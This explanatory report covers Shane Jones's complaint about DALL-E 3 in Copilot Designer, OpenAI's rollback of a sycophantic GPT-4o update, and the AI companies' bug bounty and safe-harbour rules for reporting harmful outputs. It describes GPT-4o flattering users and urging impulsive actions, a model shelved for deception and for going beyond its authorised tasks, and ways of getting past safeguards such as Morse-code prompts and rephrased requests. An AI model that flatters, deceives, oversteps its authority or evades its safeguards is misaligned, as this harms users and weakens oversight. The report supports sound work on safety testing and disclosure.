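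None of these tests shows how often the fault occurred. Jones wrote that sexualised women appeared in "some of the pictures", and he collected 200 troubling images, but he did not report how many pictures he had generated in total. Microsoft was advertising the product to "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." in a Super Bowl commercial, so even a low rate would be hard to defend.

Jones argued that both companies had known about this fault before DALL-E 3's release. He quoted OpenAI's October 2023 system card, a public report on the model's risks, in which OpenAI acknowledged that harmless prompts "could occasionally lead DALL·E-early to generate suggestive or borderline racy content", especially in images of women. This shows that OpenAI knew about the tendency in an early version. It doesn't show how common the tendency was in the version that Microsoft's customers used, for which Jones's own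 pictures are better evidence.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI replied

Microsoft first replied publicly on 30 January, in GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3 safety*. It said that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had recommended that Jones use its "robust internal reporting channels" so that it could test his claims before he made them public. It also said that it had investigated his report and confirmed that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generators, and that it was contacting him about any remaining concerns.

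Microsoft later added that it had encouraged Jones to use OpenAI's normal reporting channels because his report concerned an OpenAI product. It also said that a senior Microsoft product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI, which had investigated "right away".

OpenAI said that it had investigated the report as soon as it arrived, and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. It said it had tried to filter the most explicit sexual and violent material out of DALL-E 3's training data, and had built image classifiers to steer the model away from harmful pictures. OpenAI added that in ChatGPT and its own DALL-E service it also declined requests that named a public figure, refused messages that broke its policies, and checked every picture before the user saw it, and that it used outside experts for red teaming.

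Jones replied to Microsoft's suggestion that he had gone public before giving it a chance to investigate. He said he had used the internal channel and that Microsoft had closed his case within a day. He also said that, as of five o'clock that afternoon, nobody from Microsoft had contacted him to discuss his concerns.

It is harder to say who was right about the bypass, partly because neither company published its tests. Jones claimed to have got past "some of" the safeguards, and a technique can defeat one filter without producing anything that the company's testers consider a violation. The companies may also have tested his technique after the system had changed. AIWI's *Shane Jones*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI industry whistleblowers, reports that OpenAI later met Jones to discuss his concerns. OpenAI also publicly thanked him for discovering that prompts in Morse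 code could produce images that ChatGPT would have refused to make from the same request in English. This suggests that he was a capable tester, but it does not show whether he was right about the bypass in December.

The companies' January denials covered only the bypass. In March, when Jones's complaint was mainly about the pictures that harmless prompts produced, Microsoft gave CNBC another statement. Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* reproduces it. Microsoft promised to address "any and all concerns employees have in accordance with our company policies" and said it appreciated their work in testing its technology. It again encouraged staff to use its internal channels for "safety bypasses or concerns" that might affect its services or partners, so that it could test their claims. Microsoft did not dispute or explain the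 pictures in the statement.

AIWI reports that, according to a Microsoft spokesperson, the company had arranged meetings for Jones with staff who worked on responsible AI. Jones describes meeting the product's managers. He says the meetings led neither to the product's withdrawal nor to the warnings he wanted.

### What changed afterwards

Within two days of the March letters, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts Jones had reported, including "pro choice". It also blocked "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. It began blocking requests for images of teenagers with assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. A spokesperson told CNBC that Microsoft was "putting additional controls in place" to strengthen its filters and reduce misuse.

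The changes were narrow. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing*, CNBC could still generate images of car accidents with pools of blood and mutilated faces, and the prompt "automobile accident" still produced images of women in lacy clothing sitting on wrecked cars. The tool refused when Windows Central's writer entered the same prompt, but it complied when he rephrased it as a polite question. None of his images showed women in lacy clothing.

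These results suggest that Microsoft had mostly blocked particular words. Blocking words is quick and stops the worst known cases, but it doesn't change what the model tends to generate. It also blocks legitimate requests, such as a student's request for a picture for a presentation on abortion law. Microsoft acknowledged in its refusal message that safe content "can be blocked by mistake".

Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer in response to the complaint. AIWI's undated case study describes Jones as still working at Microsoft and still testing AI products in his spare time.

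The FTC confirmed that it had received Jones's letter but declined to comment further, according to the Associated Press article *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024). AIWI found no public information on whether the FTC or Microsoft's board acted on any of his requests. The FTC is investigating Microsoft, including Copilot, but *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes this as a competition inquiry into whether the company illegally monopolises parts of the business software market. There is no indication that Jones's complaint prompted it.

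### Two companies and no owner

OpenAI trained DALL-E 3. Microsoft put its own filters around the model, ran Copilot Designer, and decided how to advertise it and what age rating to give it. A harmful picture could therefore come from the model, from a gap in Microsoft's filters, or from the way the model and filters worked together, and someone typing prompts into Copilot Designer could not tell which.

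Jones told O'Brien that the "core issue" was DALL-E, but that ChatGPT users would not get the same harmful pictures because OpenAI's safeguards were different. If so, an OpenAI engineer could try "car accident" in ChatGPT, see nothing wrong and close the report. Microsoft's security team had already closed its own case and referred Jones to OpenAI. Both companies would have a sensible reason for closing the report, but Copilot Designer would still produce pictures of women in their underwear.

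So OpenAI was probably the wrong company to ask about the harmless prompts. Microsoft could have fixed or withdrawn Copilot Designer without OpenAI's help. Suspending DALL-E 3 everywhere, as Jones had proposed in December, would also have removed it from products that handled those prompts better.

Responsibility was divided inside Microsoft as well. Report It Now dealt with threats to the company's network and accounts, while AI problems went to the Office of Responsible AI. According to Jones's letter to the board, that office's email address forwarded messages to five employees. People who wrote to it received no tracking number or promised response time. Jones also says that a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team. If his account of that conversation is accurate, the people who could fix the pictures were not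 seeing the reports about them.

Jones told CNBC that if the product began spreading harmful images around the world, there would be "no place to report it, no phone number to call". He was exaggerating a little, since he had found several places to report it, but nobody he reached had both the authority to change the product and a duty to answer him. People outside the company had trouble too. The Decoder describes an artist, Josh McDuffie, who found prompts that produced images of the mutilated heads of well-known politicians and said he had been reporting them to Microsoft for weeks without a reply.

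The company that ships the product is usually better placed than the model's developer to take responsibility for a report like this. It can test the exact combination of model and filters that its customers use, and can block a prompt or withdraw the product without waiting for the developer. The developer may have to make the deeper repair, perhaps by retraining the model, and needs to know about the fault because other products may share it. But the product company can pass the report on and keep its own case open until it has checked that the repair works. Microsoft says it passed Jones's report on, but it had also closed his security case, and it is unclear whether anyone there was responsible for following up.

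The main objection is that the product company has a commercial reason to keep selling. Jones contrasted Microsoft with Google, which temporarily stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people in February 2024 after the chatbot drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers. Google had built both the model and the product, so it could not refer complaints to another company. Widespread public ridicule probably also hurried its decision.

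In its public statements on the case, Microsoft tells employees to use its internal channels but does not specify which one is for a harmful image, who must answer or how soon. Jones described the mailbox in March 2024, and the arrangements may have improved since. *Addressing AI and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Risks* describes how Microsoft guards against sexual images of minors by modifying users' prompts, instructing the model to refuse sexual requests involving minors, and showing users a warning or refusal. An employee who finds a harmful image despite such safeguards should ask for a case number and the name of the person who can change the product.

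## GPT-4o in April 2025: testers' doubts before a release

In April 2025, some testers at OpenAI thought that a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, "felt" slightly off. Their doubt was much harder to demonstrate than the complaint about Copilot Designer, for which the Microsoft engineer had 200 pictures to show people. OpenAI released the new version anyway and withdrew it within days.

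The fault was sycophancy, which OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes as being "overly flattering or agreeable". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that when one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

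Flattery about a café does little harm, but flattery is dangerous when the user plans to stop taking medication or believes that his family is plotting against him. In its second, fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company treated this as a safety matter because it could harm users' mental health and encourage emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and many had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice.

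### How the update went wrong

OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them.

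OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If so, testing each change separately could easily have missed the problem, and only the checks on the combined model had a good chance of catching it.

### What each check showed

The first check was a set of offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed collections of prompts. They cover subjects such as maths and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. The results "generally looked good", including those on behaviour, but none of the evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

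Experienced model designers then tested the model hands-on, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought its behaviour was slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team found this version, known internally as HH, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the team had already named the problem, its doubt was much less vague than OpenAI's account suggests, though OpenAI may mean only that nobody recorded the problem as a formal finding.

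The safety tests mostly checked for harm that a malicious user could do with the model, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch. Its account does not include HH's safety results, but the newspaper reports that the few versions chosen for the next stage had scored highest on intelligence and safety. A sycophantic model could pass tests like these because it can harm users who have no bad intentions.

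The last check in OpenAI's list is an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. The newspaper reports that the vibe check came after this test, so the testers may have been objecting to a version that users had already preferred.

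OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

### Five days in April

The release and withdrawal went quickly:

- **24–25 April:** OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday and completed it on Friday.
- **27 April:** By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm.
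- **28 April:** On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **29 April:** By late Tuesday all users had the older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

The older version, GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG to preserve its improvements in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman had received odd emails from users who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

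Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for less than a week, so it probably accounts for few of these cases. Blocking its release would have spared users a few bad days, but it would not have solved the wider problem.

### Why good results were little comfort

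OpenAI weighed the testers' vague doubt against favourable measurements that had little bearing on it. The offline evaluations did not track sycophancy, so good scores were weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic. The A/B test was even less reassuring, because people who enjoy flattery will prefer a flattering model.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose the testers' unease implies a 20 per cent chance that the new version is sycophantic. Suppose also that a sycophantic version wins an A/B test 80 per cent of the time, and any other version 50 per cent. After a win, the chance of sycophancy is

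(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

or 29 per cent. The win is good evidence that users like the model, but it should make the company slightly more worried about this particular fault.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the "biggest miss" was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That seems right, but OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days to test the model for sycophancy.

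Tests for sycophancy already existed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces them to work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeat the answer a user prefers. Sharma and colleagues later tested five AI assistants for answers that matched users' views or copied their mistakes. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and the company's researchers were working on related tests that were not yet part of the release process.

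Models become harder to withdraw once people are attached to them, which weakens the best argument for releasing first, that a company can quickly undo an update. OpenAI withdrew HH in about a day, but when it tried to retire GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, users objected so strongly that it restored access for paying subscribers. It retired the model in February 2026. By then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

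### What OpenAI promised

The second account commits OpenAI to several changes:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as grounds to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
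- In some cases it would let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

There is good evidence that OpenAI began to measure sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes results from the system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. On prompts chosen to draw out sycophancy, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy became 69 per cent less common in conversations with free users and 75 per cent less common with paying users.

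*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside study, found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in ChatGPT and disagreed with users more often, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

OpenAI later added evaluations for mental health and emotional reliance, but it still released models with slightly worse scores. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on both than the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives a score of 0.963 for emotional reliance, down from 0.995 for the previous model. The company says the drop was not statistically significant and that it saw no increase in undesirable responses in online trials. The card has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for it internally.

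The promise about announcements also seems to have had some effect. In August 2026 the company published *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which gave safety evaluations for an incremental update to ChatGPT. There is little public evidence about the alpha phase.

### Did behaviour ever block a release?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI shelved it even though it had become better at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

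This shows that OpenAI will block a launch over behaviour, but the decision was easier than the one in April 2025. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after several security incidents. There seems to be no public case of it keeping the harder part of its promise, which is to block a release because testers are uneasy even when the measurements look good.

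### Turning a hunch into a number

A less serious problem shows how a company can check a tester's impression. OpenAI had promised to let users choose among several default personalities. The training for one of them, "Nerdy", accidentally rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation.

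OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT since the launch. In a later analysis, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". When employees noticed the habit again while testing GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it and did not hold back the model, which was proportionate because the fault was harmless.

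The researcher knew which words to count, but a company also needs ways to find faults that nobody has thought of. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method OpenAI developed for this. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimate how common each known kind will be after release.

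The method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 84 per cent of cases where the rate changed by at least half. It can still be badly wrong about the rate itself. It predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. It also tests only one reply at a time, so it may miss sycophancy that builds up over a conversation.

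### Answering every doubt

One objection to heeding testers' doubts is that every update changes how a model sounds, and somebody will usually dislike the change. If any uneasy tester could stop a release, OpenAI would release very little, and users would have to wait for real improvements. OpenAI promised to block launches over qualitative signals but did not say how many testers must object or how strongly.

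A better rule would require a written answer to each concern before launch. The tester would describe what seemed wrong and attach a conversation or two, and someone with the authority to block the release would reply. The reply might be a test result, a fix, or a decision to accept the risk, with a reason and a plan for monitoring it. A concern would then delay a release only until someone had answered it properly.

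"Harmless, but count them after launch" would have been an adequate answer to concerns about the goblins, but "users preferred it" would have looked like a weak answer to a complaint that HH flattered users. A reviewer might have asked for a quick test on, say, a hundred bad business plans. The test would have needed a fixed standard for excessive praise, because comparing HH only with GG could have made HH's praise look normal.

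The rule could lead staff to write empty replies to get through the list, and lawyers may not want the list to exist. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). But Slack messages also leave a record, and a company is probably better off if its files contain both the warning and a sensible answer to it.

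Commercial pressure is a more serious difficulty. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Someone responsible for meeting that target should not decide alone whether a concern about flattery has been answered. OpenAI's promise to approve behaviour explicitly at each launch comes close to the rule but does not guarantee that a tester who raises a doubt will get a reply.

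## Outside testers: where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send reports of harmful outputs

OpenAI's own testers could discuss their doubts about GPT-4o in a Slack channel. Someone outside the company has to find the right form or email address, and the best-known ones are for software flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting defined kinds of flaw. The three companies refuse to pay for reports of most harmful model answers but still ask people to submit them. They differ more in what they promise people who report.

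### A stock list and a poison

Suppose Marta, a freelance security researcher, is testing whether one chatbot account can open files uploaded by another, which is the kind of ordinary software flaw that bounties reward. She uploads a made-up stock list for a garden centre and asks for a summary to check that the upload worked. The summary ends with what look like detailed instructions for making a poison from products on the list.

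Company policies on harmful answers are mostly about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. She got her answer by accident, without a jailbreak, so she has to work out how the policies apply. She also still has to finish her test. If it shows that one account can read another's files, she will have two unrelated problems to report, probably to two different teams.

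### OpenAI's two bounties and its feedback form

If the chatbot is ChatGPT, Marta probably started with OpenAI's security programme on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies. A critical flaw in a core product can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

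Under its rules as they stood in November 2025, OpenAI's bug bounty programme does not pay for reports about the content of prompts and responses. Such content is "strictly out of scope" unless it also has a directly verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. One of OpenAI's examples of an out-of-scope report is getting the model to explain how to do bad things. Researchers may not submit these findings through Bugcrowd. OpenAI asks for them through its model behaviour feedback form instead, so that its own researchers can use them to improve the model.

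In the same passage, OpenAI promises its own safe harbour for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". OpenAI will therefore not pay Marta for the recipe, but the safe harbour covers research into the problem. The rules also override OpenAI's other agreements where they conflict, which should help her if the ordinary terms of use forbid something the rules allow.

In return she must use only her own accounts, avoid harming other users and keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. It isn't clear how this release process applies to a harmful answer, because a report sent through the feedback form may never reach the security team. If Marta wants to write about the recipe problem, she will have to ask OpenAI whether she can.

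In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for risks that are not security flaws in the usual sense (OpenAI, 2026). Much of it concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, for example in a web browser. OpenAI pays researchers who show that an attacker's text can take over someone's agent and make it leak data or do harm. It also pays for reports of answers that reveal its proprietary information and of ways to evade account bans. The programme excludes jailbreaks, along with breaches of OpenAI's content policy that have no demonstrable impact, such as rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine.

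OpenAI might still pay for a report of the recipe under an exception, decided case by case, for flaws that open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Engineers could repair a specific fault that makes the file-summary feature produce poison recipes from stock lists, so a report of such a fault is a stronger candidate than a report of a recipe that appeared once for no apparent reason.

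Trying to qualify for a reward could lead Marta to repeat tests she shouldn't. OpenAI accepts a report of an agent takeover only if the takeover works at least half the time, which a researcher can show only by repeating it. That standard is sensible when the agent leaks a dummy file, but she should not rerun a request that produced a poison recipe.

### Anthropic's two addresses

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical flaws in the company's websites and systems. It excludes adversarial testing of models and "content issues with model prompts and responses", but Anthropic invites people to email safety issues and jailbreaks to usersafety@anthropic.com. The company's public bounty, on the bounty platform HackerOne, also covers technical flaws and excludes model issues, but its May 2026 version asks people to send safety issues to modelbugbounty@anthropic.com.

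The newer modelbugbounty address looks like a replacement for usersafety@anthropic.com. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) published this version of the bounty policy and closed an earlier disclosure programme on HackerOne. The last full text of that programme also gave the modelbugbounty address. But in July, Anthropic (2026) was still telling users in its Transparency Hub, which summarises its safety practices, to write to usersafety@anthropic.com.

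The same team may read both mailboxes, but an outsider can't tell. Marta came through the bounty, so modelbugbounty@anthropic.com is the natural choice, and she can try the other address if nobody answers. Anthropic promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days, though it is unclear whether that includes emails about a model's answers.

Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. The stock list and her request are nearly as sensitive as the recipe, so she can leave them out of her first email, give the date, time and account, and ask for a secure way to send the rest.

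In both policies, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith efforts "to research and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with this Policy", and it alone decides which efforts qualify. Marta was looking for a software flaw, which the policies cover, so she should not lose this protection because of an accidental answer. If she then uploads other stock lists to see which poisons the model will explain, she is testing the model's behaviour. Anthropic has invited her to report what she finds, but it has not clearly promised to take no legal action over this further testing.

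Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is for people who want to test the model, and is open only to accepted applicants. They get free access to a special version of the model for authorised red teaming. They can earn up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works on many different questions, so a single harmful output found by accident would not qualify.

### Google's feedback button

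Google set up a separate reward programme for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the top reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as the Gemini app. Google also pays for reports of attacks that leak sensitive information, which are close to what Marta was originally testing.

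*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs concerns about content to the feedback tool inside each product, so the recipe belongs there. According to the announcement, the tool captures details that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the model's behaviour, such as the model version and the user's context. That is a good reason to use it, because Marta may not know which version of the model she was using. But people also use feedback buttons to complain about dull answers, and the announcement promises neither a reply nor a case number, so she should make her own note of what she reported and when.

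By October 2023, Google had excluded harmful or false content that users generate in their own sessions, and directed users to a separate channel for reporting it. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still had the same exclusion in early 2025.

Google's general reward rules offer less legal protection than the other companies' policies. The February 2025 version contains no promise not to sue. It says that testing "must not violate any law", and Google warns that it might not restore an account it disables because of testing. Google therefore recommends using a separate account for tests, and Mark Russo's suspension shows why that is good advice. Google may make firmer promises in a particular programme's rules, so anyone testing its AI products should read the current AI rules first.

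### Payment, reporting and permission

The main differences are these:

| Programme | Where to send a harmful answer | What earns no reward | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty (rules of November 2025) | Model behaviour feedback form | Prompts and responses with no direct effect on security | Safe harbour that includes research on model issues |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | The bounty, if there is a direct path to harm and a discrete fix | Jailbreaks, and content breaches without demonstrable impact | None mentioned in the launch announcement |
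| Anthropic's disclosure policy (February 2025) | usersafety@anthropic.com | Adversarial testing of models and content issues | No legal action over good-faith research within the policy |
| Anthropic's public bounty (May 2026) | modelbugbounty@anthropic.com | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | The same promise |
| Anthropic's invited programme (March 2026) | HackerOne, for accepted participants | Jailbreaks that work only on narrow questions | Permission for authorised red teaming |
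| Google's AI programme (October 2025) | Feedback tool in the product | Jailbreaks and other content issues | No promise not to sue in the general rules of February 2025 |

In a bounty policy, "out of scope" usually means that the company will not pay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a place to report harmful answers, and each says that it uses or wants such reports. A researcher who lives on bounties could easily misread "out of scope" to mean that the company isn't interested, and would have little reason to fill in another form unpaid. But the person who found a poison recipe by accident may be the only one able to report it.

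Companies differ on whether "out of scope" also ends permission to keep testing. OpenAI explicitly keeps its safe harbour for research on model issues, within its rules. Anthropic ties its promise to research under a policy that excludes such testing, so a cautious reader would assume the promise doesn't cover it. Under Google's general rules, the answer depends on the law and the product's terms.

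Marta can still finish the file-access test, which remains in scope, using a different dummy file that doesn't mention chemicals. If she also wants to study the recipe problem, she should first email bugbounty@anthropic.com, Anthropic's address for questions about whether research fits its bounty policy. A written answer would be much more reliable than her own interpretation of the policy.

Even the best of these promises not to sue cannot bind a prosecutor or another company whose systems the tester accesses, and none removes criminal liability for CSAM. The company that made the promise may also still be able to close her account.

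### Stricter rules for dangerous biology

Companies treat harmful answers about dangerous pathogens much more carefully than other harmful answers. If the summary had explained how to make a pathogen easier to spread, Marta could still have reported it through the ordinary channels. But the programmes that pay for such findings are private, and they control what their testers ask and what they may later say.

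In its first programme for its ChatGPT agent, the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI invited vetted testers to find one prompt that would make the agent answer ten set questions on biological and chemical safety, starting from a clean chat each time. It offered $25,000 to the first tester who succeeded and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts. A non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers and findings, as well as the testers' communications.

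A year later, OpenAI (2026) turned a successor to this scheme into a continuing private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. The challenge again uses predefined questions.

Anthropic also gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions. It pays according to how detailed and accurate the answers are. Participants may say publicly that the programme exists and that they took part. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, how the safeguards work or any jailbreak they found, "even resolved ones".

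With a fixed set of questions, the company can have specialists prepare a marking scheme in advance and can compare testers' results. Testers also don't need to invent dangerous questions of their own, which would produce new dangerous answers that somebody has to check and store. Selecting participants limits how many people see the material, although a short application cannot reveal everything about someone's intentions.

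By the usual standards of software security, secrecy is harder to justify once a flaw is fixed, because publication teaches other programmers to avoid the same mistake. A description of a repaired leak between accounts is also fairly harmless. But instructions for culturing a pathogen remain dangerous after the company has fixed the model, and a jailbreak may also work on other companies' models or on an older version that people can still use.

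This secrecy can delay warnings to other developers. In its ordinary disclosure policy, Anthropic tells researchers that they are free to report similar vulnerabilities elsewhere and that it will "never attempt to restrict such disclosures". But a participant in the invited programme who finds that the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model would apparently need Anthropic's consent to warn the competitor. Even if consent is easy to get, waiting for it leaves the competitor's users exposed. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the fix worked.

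Companies can report on an evaluation without publishing all of it. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Under STREAM, developers should describe how they built and scored a test so that outsiders can judge the result, but they can withhold hazardous details, such as the text of sensitive questions. A developer could publish the number of questions, the scoring method and the model's score without the answers.

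Marta hasn't signed an agreement, but she can follow the same principle. She can tell the public that a garden-centre stock list produced instructions for a weapon, and leave out the instructions.

### The case for broader protection

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms of service discourage independent safety research by forbidding many of the things researchers need to do. They asked companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect the researchers from losing their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies for the technical safe harbour.

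The second commitment matters because a company can ban an account without going to court. An automated system may ban an account that keeps producing harmful text long before anyone reads the owner's explanation, and the ban ends the research. A researcher who can't risk losing her account also has a reason to test a different company's model, even if it isn't the one that most needs testing.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* gives companies a ready-made text for much of this. It protects good-faith testing of a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", as long as the tester tries to avoid harm and uses the results mainly to make the system safer. An unrequested poison recipe is surely an unintended outcome. A company that adopts the statement makes several promises:

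- It exempts the research, on a limited basis, from terms of service that would interfere with it.
- It will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing its technical protections.
- If somebody else sues, it will make known on request that the work was good-faith research, as far as it has the information.

The promises protect researchers only once a company adopts them, and they cover only the company's own AI systems and findings reported to it while the programme is active. Anthropic's public bounty is on HackerOne, but the AI safe harbour entry in its May 2026 record was blank. Unless Anthropic says otherwise, Marta should rely on the narrower promise in the policy itself.

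The companies have serious reasons for excluding harmful answers from their bounties. OpenAI says that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. To run a bounty, a company must be able to tell whether a flaw is new, who found it first and when it has been fixed. If a model sometimes explains how to make poisons, a thousand people could each submit a different recipe, and it would be hard to tell whether they had found one flaw or many. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format" for content because its main purpose is to encourage and promptly reward reports of security and abuse problems.

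The volume of reports is another reason. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its separate programme for open-source software, at least until the end of the year. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had announced in January that they were ending their own bounty. A reward for every harmful answer would probably attract far more reports, since typing a question into a chatbot takes no programming skills. It would also pay people to make models produce dangerous text.

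These are good reasons not to pay for harmful answers, but much weaker reasons to withhold legal protection, which is little burden to the company and does not reward anyone for sending in a hundred recipes. OpenAI's security rules already separate payment from legal protection. Offenders could pose as researchers to get legal protection too. HackerOne's conditions partly address this, since a person who keeps the recipe for later use is not doing good-faith research. But the company usually has to decide who is sincere, and when it reserves that decision to itself, as Anthropic does, an honest researcher can't be sure in advance that she is protected.

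A later paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), focuses more on what happens to a report after someone sends it. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and protect the people who report them, and a shared body to pass each report to every company it affects.

Software security has had something like this for decades in CVE numbers, which come from a public catalogue of software flaws and let everyone who uses a faulty program refer to the same fault. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to some flaws in its software, but it excludes model behaviour and asks people to report that through "dedicated channels". If Marta tries her stock list on three companies' chatbots and gets the recipe from all of them, she has to report it by form to OpenAI, by email to Anthropic and by pressing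 a button for Google. None of the three would necessarily learn that the others had the same fault.

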